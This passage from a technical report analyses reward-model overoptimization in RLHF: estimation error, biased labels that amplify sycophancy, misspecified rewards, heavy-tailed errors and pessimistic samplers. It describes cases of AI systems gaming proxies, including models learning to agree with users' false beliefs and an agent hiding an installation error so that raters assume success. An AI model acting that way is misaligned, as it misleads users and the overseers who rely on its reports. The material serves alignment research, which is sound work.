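Realizability sets approximation error to zero, and the assumption about labels sets label bias to zero. This leaves only the estimation error, proxy − r_fit, so all the overoptimization in these theorems comes from it. The theorems prove that pessimism works against overoptimization caused by estimation error. Because they assume the other two errors are zero, they cannot establish how much of the overoptimization seen with human labels comes from estimation error, which has to be measured empirically.

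### How much reward a dataset can buy

The theorems above limit what particular methods can lose. Aouad and colleagues ask what any method could gain from M comparisons. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible as answers. The developer fixes the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the policy may depart from the reference policy by at most K nats of KL divergence. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

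σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and with well-chosen comparisons a developer can achieve a gain of the same order. For fixed p, the attainable gain is therefore of order √min(log M, K).

The proof treats each limit separately. A policy that picks the best of e^K random responses uses at most K nats, and the best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2K) above average. A short inequality shows that no policy limited to K nats can do better. For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so the expected reward of each of those is the average. Even a developer who knew the compared responses' exact rewards could do no better than pick the best admissible one, and the largest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

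To show that this order can be reached, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked admissible response. With noisy labels, ranking by share of wins does almost as well when M is large. Because the number of ranked responses is only about the square root of the number of comparisons, the logarithm is halved, and the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about √2.

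The result implies that the optimization budget K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger K risks overoptimization. The result also suggests that large increases in data bring small gains. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only 1.4-fold, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, about 130 billion.

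Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N with each proxy at many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They also reweighted the same responses to match an ideal KL-penalized policy, and the results were nearly identical.

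With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy, and 98.9% and 97.2% for the larger ones. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M accounts for 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, the fits drop to about 95–96%, and log M fits slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy.

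These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M or M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M, which nearly doubles over the same range, because each fit has only ten points and a free intercept. All four candidate formulas grow without limit, so none represents a curve that approaches a ceiling, even though the theory implies one when K is fixed.

The larger datasets in the experiment also cover more prompts and give the proxy more weight updates. At 300 comparisons per prompt, the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Training updates the weights once per 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data is updated only once. Longer training might have helped it, though Gao and colleagues found no benefit from repeated passes over 2,000 comparisons.

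The proof also explains how high the gold reward can peak, but it doesn't explain why the reward then declines. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected gold reward given the data. A higher average score on this proxy always means a higher expected gold reward, so optimization never does harm. The decline has to be explained by the ways real reward models fall short of this ideal. The experiment also measures the peak, but Aouad and colleagues found it by consulting the gold reward, and a developer with only a proxy wouldn't know where to stop.

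### The same law with biased labels

Like the original gold-reward experiment, this one excludes label bias by design, so it can't show that data is the main constraint when people do the labeling. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Such tests might show a close fit to their formula even if raters are biased. Suppose raters' choices follow r_label rather than r*. The proof still applies with r_label in place of the gold reward, so the attainable gain in r_label still grows with √log M. If r_label and r* are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gain in true reward is ρ times what it would be with unbiased labels. That gain is still linear in √log M, but with a different slope, so a close fit is equally compatible with no bias and with heavy bias.

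Because the attainable gain grows slowly with the amount of data, removing a bias can help as much as collecting far more data. In the earlier best-of-100 example, where raters also liked length, ρ is about 0.89, so removing the bias would raise the attainable gain by 12%. A developer with 10,000 comparisons and a large enough KL budget would need 100,000 to raise √log M by the same 12%.

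## The case that biased labels make the reward wrong at any data size

The theorems behind pessimism leave out label bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead leaves out estimation error and allows raters to be biased. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. A reward model that perfectly fits biased raters' comparisons learns their bias, and optimization then favors the responses that benefit from it.

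Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the false belief.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

A reward that people write by hand, like ROUGE, can be misspecified but has no estimation error. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulated tasks and sorted the flaws into three types. For a traffic controller that should keep commutes short and acceleration low (to limit carbon emissions), the types look like this:

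- wrong weights: the reward includes both goals but penalizes acceleration too little
- wrong concept: the reward measures congestion by average speed instead of average commute time
- wrong scope: the city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets

When the controller drove a car trying to merge onto a highway, the effect of the second flaw depended on the size of the policy network. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car raised average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average commute time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

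The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly as the network grew. It fell for one of the four rewards with wrong weights and three of the four that used a wrong concept, but these numbers are too small to rank the types. In most cases the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would have given a developer little warning.

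Raters can make all three mistakes. In the earlier example, raters who liked length used the wrong weights, and a rater who mistakes agreement for helpfulness is using the wrong concept. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the problem of scope, where raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent runs into an error while installing software and can hide the error message. A rater who sees no message may assume that the installation worked. Even with infinitely many comparisons, standard RLHF then learns how good the outcome looks to the rater, and the best policy by that standard hides its errors. A developer who knew what raters infer from what they see could sometimes work out the true reward. In other cases, several different true rewards would produce the same choices.

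### How optimization changes a behavior

Shapira and colleagues first take the reward as given and ask how optimizing it changes the frequency of some behavior. As before, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength τ reweights responses by exp(r/τ). Let g be any bounded measure of the behavior. Its new average is the reference policy's average of g × exp(r/τ), divided by the average of exp(r/τ). Subtracting the old average of g gives

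change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/τ)) / average of exp(r/τ),

where the covariance and the average run over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The denominator is always positive, so the covariance decides the direction. Optimization makes a behavior more common if responses that show it tend to have larger values of exp(r/τ).

Best-of-N follows a similar formula. The average of g changes by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the reference policy's responses whose reward is less than or equal to that of a given response.

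For sycophancy, let g be 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write m_agree and m_correct for the average of exp(r/τ) among agreeing and correcting answers. The covariance formula then reduces to a rule for the odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × m_agree / m_correct.

When optimization is weak, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. If p is the reference policy's share of agreeing answers, the change in that share is roughly

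p(1 − p) × (mean reward gap) / τ.

The mean reward gap is the average reward of answers that agree with the user minus the average reward of answers that correct the user. If this gap is positive, some optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To connect the gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, log[P/(1 − P)]. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the reference policy.

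Their theorem states that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when the mixed-pair statistic is positive. The proof shows the stronger result that the two quantities are equal. With unlimited data, the fitted reward difference between two answers is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, and averaging these differences over mixed pairs gives the difference between the two groups' average rewards.

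In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think the answer is yes. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, corrects the user gently 40% of the time and corrects them bluntly the other 40%. Raters choose agreement over a gentle correction 62% of the time and over a blunt one 82% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5 and 1.5. The mixed-pair statistic is the average of these log-odds, 1.0.

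If raters also choose gentle over blunt corrections 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with rewards of 1.5 for agreeing, 1 for a gentle correction and 0 for a blunt one. Corrections average 0.5, so the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting is also 1.0. Let the true reward be 1 for a gentle correction and 0 for the other two, assuming the user ignores a blunt correction. The raters' only mistake is overrating agreement by 1.5 points.

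| KL penalty τ | Share of agreeing answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, so overoptimization occurs without any estimation error. Gentle corrections become more common as long as their proxy reward of 1 is above the policy's average. The average passes 1 near τ = 1, after which agreement replaces gentle corrections as well as blunt ones. The same happens with best-of-N, where agreeing answers win 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

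Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is little agreement to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. But the increase stays small only under mild optimization. Suppose the reference policy agreed once in 1,000 answers and split the rest evenly between gentle and blunt corrections. The share of answers that agree would rise to only 0.24% at τ = 1, but to about 23% at τ = 0.1.

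### Where the sign can mislead

Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose all corrections have the same reward. Four-fifths of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other fifth, which endorse the belief in an alarming way, do so only 2% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of mixed pairs, but the statistic is −0.10, because the log-odds for the alarming answers are far enough below zero to outweigh the rest.

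The negative sign applies only to weak optimization, so it should not reassure a developer. In this example, agreement becomes more common for any τ below about 17, which is still a very strong penalty when rewards differ by a few points. The policy drops the alarming answers and gives more of the mildly agreeable ones. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very highly rated corrections eventually reverse a tilt toward agreement. The mean gap is therefore a poor guide to heavily optimized models, and the odds rule with the actual τ is safer.

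The theorem also needs the Bradley–Terry model to be right. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which raters' choices violate the model, the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07. For raters who depart from the model only a little, they prove that

mean reward gap ≥ mixed-pair statistic − ε/[δ(1 − δ)].

Here ε is the average error in the model's choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and both the raters' and the model's probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. When all mixed pairs are alike, a statistic of 0.22 means that raters choose agreement about 56% of the time.

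### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the reward gap in real reward models. They used factual questions from existing benchmarks in which the user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and to correct mistakes. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

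On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. On the other 60–70%, the correcting answers had the higher average reward.

Next they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. Increasing N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fewer on the other prompts. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

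The best-of-N result is less surprising than it may seem. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the best-of-N formula nearly guarantees the direction of the result if the two sets of answers are alike. The experiment also shows that the reward model's bias carries over from answers written to specification to answers another model gives without such instructions.

The measured tilt may also include a preference for style. Answers written to support the user may sound warmer and more confident than corrections, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment.

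They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because the rater is then the person who holds the false belief. A well-known failure fits this conjecture. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. The episode can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

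### A penalty on agreement

Since more labels from the same raters won't remove the bias, the correction has to use information from somewhere else. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the prompt contains a false belief and the answer endorses it:

corrected reward = r − λ × (1 if the answer endorses the false belief, otherwise 0).

They choose λ so that optimization doesn't make agreement more common than it was under the reference policy. By the odds rule, this requires

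λ = τ log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if that is negative. Among all policies that meet the condition, the resulting one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the reward model learned about everything else.

In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.67 at τ = 0.25. At τ = 0.25, the penalty lowers agreement from 78% to its starting level of 20%, but no further. The average true reward rises from 0.21 to 0.79 because the policy still favors gentle corrections over blunt ones. Subtracting the raters' full error of 1.5 points would cut agreement to about 1% and raise the true reward to 0.97, but the developer would have to know the size of the error.

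Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Both versions need a way to detect when an answer endorses the user's position and when that position is false. Users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a neutral answer can look like a mild endorsement.

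Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but a similar one had already worked on a small scale. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighting the score so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and measured how much more positive the feedback was when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As N grew toward 32, best-of-N increased this difference with the original reward and reduced it with the penalized reward.

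The detector is also a proxy, and a policy trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Best-of-32 sampling is a mild test of a probe, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can also redirect optimization toward others correlated with it.

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges, but that may not remove the bias either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the judge was following a written constitution that discourages it. The paper proposes preventing the reward model from giving a positive weight to any behavior on a list of undesirable ones. Like the agreement penalty, this works only for biases already identified.

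### What unlimited data leaves out

The best objection to this argument is that it assumes away estimation error, the rival explanation. The theory proves that label bias is sufficient for harm, but it can't show how much of the overoptimization in real systems comes from label bias. Zhu and colleagues' theorems have the reverse limitation because they assume away label bias. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from finite data, and that the resulting errors could alter the amplification they predict.

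Shapira and colleagues tested only the second half of the causal chain, from reward to behavior, so their measurements don't settle whether biased labels made the reward wrong. The three reward models had learned from finite datasets, and they did not measure the mixed-pair statistic for the people who labeled those datasets. A reward model could favor agreement on a given prompt because its raters did, because it had seen too few comparisons involving false beliefs, or because it had learned to reward a confident tone.

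Some evidence suggests that raters are not the only source of bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's when a single feature varies, and attributes part of the mismatch to reward models magnifying slight patterns in their training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three large sets of human comparisons, often in cases where the user was right. This preference is weaker than we would expect if raters simply rewarded flattery, although Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) had found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views.

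Even a weak bias can do a lot of damage once optimization magnifies it, as in the earlier example of raters under strain. But a reward gap of the same size that arose by chance from a small sample would have the same effect, because the covariance formula depends on the reward and not on the source of its errors.

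## The case that the size and place of an error matter more than its cause

Developers usually finish the reward model before they optimize against it, so the proxy and its error, proxy − r*, are fixed functions during optimization. Some researchers therefore study how large the errors are and which responses have them, rather than what caused them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists both insufficient data and human biases as reasons why a learned reward is always somewhat wrong, and its theorems apply to errors from either source.

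### How much damage an average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take an imperfect reward model as given and ask how well any method can choose responses with it. For each prompt, they measure the error by its mean square over the reference policy's responses:

ε² = average of (proxy − r*)².

They also need the coverage coefficient of the policy that the method is supposed to match, which is again the average of π/π_ref over that policy's own responses. A policy that gives only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 100. (A high coefficient means poor coverage.)

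By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most √(coverage × ε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the proxy could be wrong by 0.5 on average over that best 1%. This happens when the error is 0.5 on each of those responses and zero on all others, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0025, equal to ε².

No method can avoid the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method, and any coverage coefficient from 16 up to the largest the reference policy allows, there is a true reward and a proxy with mean squared error ε² for which the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least

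¼ √(coverage × ε²).

In the example this is 0.125. A simple case shows why some limit of this kind must exist. If the proxy gives every response the same score, and the reference policy's responses are divided into 100 equally likely groups, any method must give at least one group a probability of 1% or less. If that group's true reward is 0.5 higher than the others', ε is again 0.05, and the method falls short of a policy that always answers from that group by at least 0.495. Here the method gives too little probability to good responses rather than too much to overrated ones, so the bound covers more than overoptimization. The bound is also a worst case over true rewards and proxies, and a developer's actual reward model may do far less harm.

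### Best-of-N and a capped alternative

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and its own coverage coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The average error on the selected responses can therefore reach about ε√(N/2). With ε = 0.05, that is 0.35 for N = 100 and 0.71 for N = 400. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang, Block and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to constants, by

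coverage × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks because more samples make it more likely that one of them is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second grows because more samples include more overrated responses. In some constructed cases, the shortfall does grow like √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), whereas the general lower bound is of order ε. If ε fell by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case shortfall would shrink only 100-fold.

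In best-of-N, one number sets both how widely the developer searches and how hard the search favors high scores. The pessimistic sampler that Huang, Block and colleagues propose separates the two. It draws N responses and gives each the weight

max(0, proxy − λ)/η,

where η sets the degree of caution and λ is chosen to make the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The ideal policy in chi-squared preference optimization has the same weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than roughly 1/η times as likely as before, however large N is. Extra samples bring the output closer to a fixed target distribution instead of pushing it further toward the highest scores.

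The sampler's shortfall is at most of order

√(coverage × ε²) + η × coverage + ε²/η.

Setting η = ε/√coverage makes the three terms equal, and the result matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, η would be 0.005, so a response could become about 200 times as likely.

None of this depends on where ε comes from. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are overrated by 0.5 and have the highest proxy scores. A developer who always picks the highest-scoring response will get one of these every time. If no response can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, they make up at most 10% of the output, and their contribution to the average error falls from 0.5 to at most 0.05. This is true whether those responses won a few comparisons by luck or raters consistently like them too much. Subtracting standard errors in the three-response example,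 by contrast, ruled out only the lucky response.

The cap limits the damage from both kinds of error but removes neither. The overrated responses can still be ten times as common as they were before optimization. If half of the reference policy's responses are overrated, they could make up the entire output even under a tenfold cap.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the sampler on problems with checkable answers. On school math problems answered by Mistral-7B, with N = 8,192 and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12% relative to the base model, while the sampler raised it by 4%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and the sampler by 53%. The comparison favors the sampler, because they report its results at the best η. They suggest that the strong reward model made few errors among the answers it scored highest. On one sample problem,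 its top-scoring answer was right.

Caution therefore limits improvement when the proxy is accurate for the responses it scores highest. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also found that the pessimistic sampler avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Their alternative uses the spread of the highest proxy scores for each prompt to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. It reached higher peaks than the pessimistic sampler and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-N.

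### Why errors among the best responses cost most

The mean squared error says nothing about which responses have the errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show how much this can matter under a KL penalty of strength τ. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and that the proxy rearranges them: responses with the same true reward get the same score, and the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If r*(u) is the true reward of responses with proxy score u, the ideal penalized policy has

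average true reward = ∫ r*(u) exp(u/τ) du / ∫ exp(u/τ) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence depends only on τ, so every such proxy uses the same amount of it. The exponential gives high scores nearly all the weight. At τ = 0.1, a response with a score of 0.95 counts about 8,100 times as much as one with a score of 0.05.

The table applies this formula to a correct proxy and two flawed ones. One flawed proxy reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and the other reverses the order of the best half.

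| KL penalty τ | KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Both flawed proxies have a mean squared error of 0.042. Reversing the worst half barely lowers the true reward, while reversing the best half leads to overoptimization, in which the true reward rises to about 0.63 and then falls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also find that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence.

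They tested the idea with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that one language model writes and another applies. To refine a rubric, they showed the first model a pair of answers and asked for criteria that would distinguish them. On comparisons between high-quality answers, rubrics refined with pairs from a stronger model matched the judge's choice 45.8% of the time, against 42.2% for rubrics refined with pairs from a weaker model (ties counted as errors). On low-quality answers, the stronger model's pairs gave slightly worse rubrics, with 66.7% agreement against 67.9%. Policies trained with rubrics from the stronger model's pairs did better in all three subject areas. On medical questions, they won 26.5% of comparisons with a stronger model, against 22.4% for policies trained with the other rubrics.

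These differences are small but in the direction the formula predicts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the same model supplied the standard for training and evaluation, as in the gold-reward experiment. The theorem also requires equally good responses to get equal scores, so it doesn't cover common errors such as preferring the longer of two equally good answers.

### Heavy tails and a KL penalty

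When rewards have no upper limit, the damage also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

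Their proof moves a little probability to responses with enormous scores. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could act like the reference policy 99% of the time and give responses with scores above 1,000 the other 1%. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. Giving responses with scores above a million once in 100,000 times produces the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above t were exp(−t) instead, the 1% policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

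If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly raise it, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward becomes very high while the true reward stays about where it started, unlike in the gold-reward experiment, where the true reward rose and then fell. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the details, and Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the divergence would more likely grow along with the reward.

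A chi-squared penalty is much harder to evade in this way. The average of π/π_ref is about 100,000 for the first policy above and 100 million for the second, so it rises as the KL divergence falls. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting this kind of divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like 1/t³. They prove a similar bound for best-of-N. Neither result guarantees that the true reward improves.

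Light-tailed errors are far less dangerous if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show that, with such errors, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit, provided the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. This extends what Gao and colleagues observed about normally distributed noise.

Existing reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.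 Zhang, Li and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments. Light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed, however.

### When error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues think that if errors are light-tailed, the gold reward most likely fell because errors and quality are not independent. In their example, true quality is standard normal. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other responses have no error. At every level of quality, the proxy is right on average and its error is light-tailed.

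If we keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, their average quality is about 0.74 for a threshold of 1 and about 0.32 for a threshold of 4. Average quality is lower at the higher threshold because a response can pass it through either extraordinary quality or a large error, and large errors are far more common. With independent errors of the same kind, average quality would have kept rising with the threshold.

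As the threshold grows, the average eventually climbs back toward 1, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because ordinary responses with quality near 1 need slightly less luck than the rest. The example still produces a decline and prevents the unlimited improvement that independence would give.

In a related result, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N ends up worse than picking at random as N grows if the proxy is least reliable on bad responses. The result assumes a bounded true reward and a normally distributed error whose spread depends on that reward. Under these assumptions, the winner's true reward approaches the level at which the spread is largest. In one simulation where the proxy was least reliable on bad responses, the selected responses got worse as N grew even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

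Best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of proxy scores. If a proxy has errors only in its top 0.1%, they can change the average true reward at N = 10 by at most 1% of the reward range, but they can dominate the result once N is in the thousands. Good results at a small N therefore do not assure a developer of good results at a much larger N.

Gui and colleagues also checked 13 public reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of proxy scores were correct less often than average. In three of these, selecting by proxy reward did harm from the start. The other tasks showed no such failure in the range tested, so a reward model can be safe to optimize on one task and harmful on another.

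### What the size of an error leaves out

Someone who blames scarce data or biased raters can accept all these theorems and still object that they take the proxy as fixed. It is fixed while the policy trains, but developers choose how to build the next one. Whether they should collect more comparisons, find better raters or change the model class depends on what caused the errors. Different causes can produce the same error function, so developers can't use it alone to decide which of these to try.

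The bounds also depend on ε, which developers usually can't measure. Developers have to set η from ε and the coverage coefficient to get the best guarantee, and Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that both may be unknown. Comparing the proxy with fresh human choices doesn't measure ε, because it gives the proxy's distance to r_label rather than to r*.

The estimate could be far off in the earlier best-of-100 example, in which raters also liked length. With 10,000 comparisons, the mean squared error was 0.35, of which 0.25 came from the preference for length and 0.10 from noise. New comparisons by the same raters could reveal only the 0.10, so a developer who relied on them would set η at about half the proper value. With a million comparisons, the mean squared error would be 0.251, of which new comparisons could reveal only 0.001, and the developer would set η at about one-sixteenth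 of the proper value. The developer would therefore apply less caution as data accumulated, although the bias had not changed.

Attempts to predict overoptimization from proxy scores alone have had mixed results. Gui and colleagues tested several statistics for predicting where limiting N would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a statistic based on the correctness of the top-scoring responses reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. Both require knowing which responses are correct. The spread of the top proxy scores doesn't require this, but it reached only 0.36. The method of Hsu and colleagues also uses only proxy scores and did well in their own experiments, but Gui and colleagues lacked the data for a controlled comparison with it.

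When answers can be checked, as in mathematics and much of programming, developers can estimate ε on a labeled sample and adjust their caution accordingly. For open-ended advice, the closest substitute for r* is usually additional human judgment, which may have the same bias as the original labels.

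## Whether errors far from the preference data are estimation errors

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike the proxy's training data. Researchers disagree about what kind of error a reward model makes on such responses. On one view, the comparisons in the training data don't determine the reward for these responses, so the score is a guess, and having raters compare some of these responses would correct the error. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) reason this way in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attributing failures to annotated examples that don't cover the range of responses a model might write.

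The opposing view is that errors far from the preference data are misspecification, because even unlimited data would not remove them. If raters compare responses sampled from the reference policy, collecting more comparisons adds more ordinary responses but none of the strange ones that optimization later finds.

The two sides have different limits in mind, one where raters label ever more of the same kind of response and another where their comparisons cover every response. This report has so far used the first limit to separate estimation error from misspecification. The choice of limit largely determines whether errors far from the preference data count as estimation errors.

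### One curve, three model classes

Let x be the length of an answer in pages, from 0 to 3, and let the true reward be 2x − x². The reward rises from 0 to its maximum of 1 at one page, then falls to 0 at two pages and −3 at three. Raters score only answers of up to one page, with lengths spread evenly over that range. Each score is the true reward plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The example uses scores instead of comparisons because the arithmetic is simpler. Three developers each fit a different model class to the same scores.

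The first developer fits a straight line. As the number of scores grows, the line converges to x + 1/6, which is typically off by only 0.07 on answers of up to a page. At three pages it predicts 3.17, which is 6.17 too high. The standard error of that prediction is 8.7/√n for n scores, or 0.87 for 100 and 0.087 for 10,000. A pessimistic developer who subtracts two standard errors will typically choose three pages once there are about 50 scores, and more scores from the same range make that choice more likely.

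The second developer fits a quadratic, which can represent the true function exactly. The standard error at three pages is 83/√n, almost ten times the line's, because the effect of a small error in curvature grows quickly with distance from the data. With 100 scores, the fitted curve ranks three pages above one page in about 31% of datasets, so plain maximization often gives a very bad result. The pessimistic choice is typically about 0.8 pages with 100 scores and approaches one page as scores accumulate.

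The third developer assumes only that rewards vary continuously and lie between −4 and 4. Unlimited scores would determine the curve up to one page, but the interval at three pages would still run from −4 to 4. Pessimistic optimization therefore stays near one page. Also assuming that the slope changes by at most 2 per page would narrow the interval at three pages only to between −3 and 4.

| Model class | Error at 3 pages, unlimited scores from 0–1 | Pessimistic choice | Error at 3 pages, unlimited scores from 0–3 | Pessimistic choice |
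|---|---|---|---|---|
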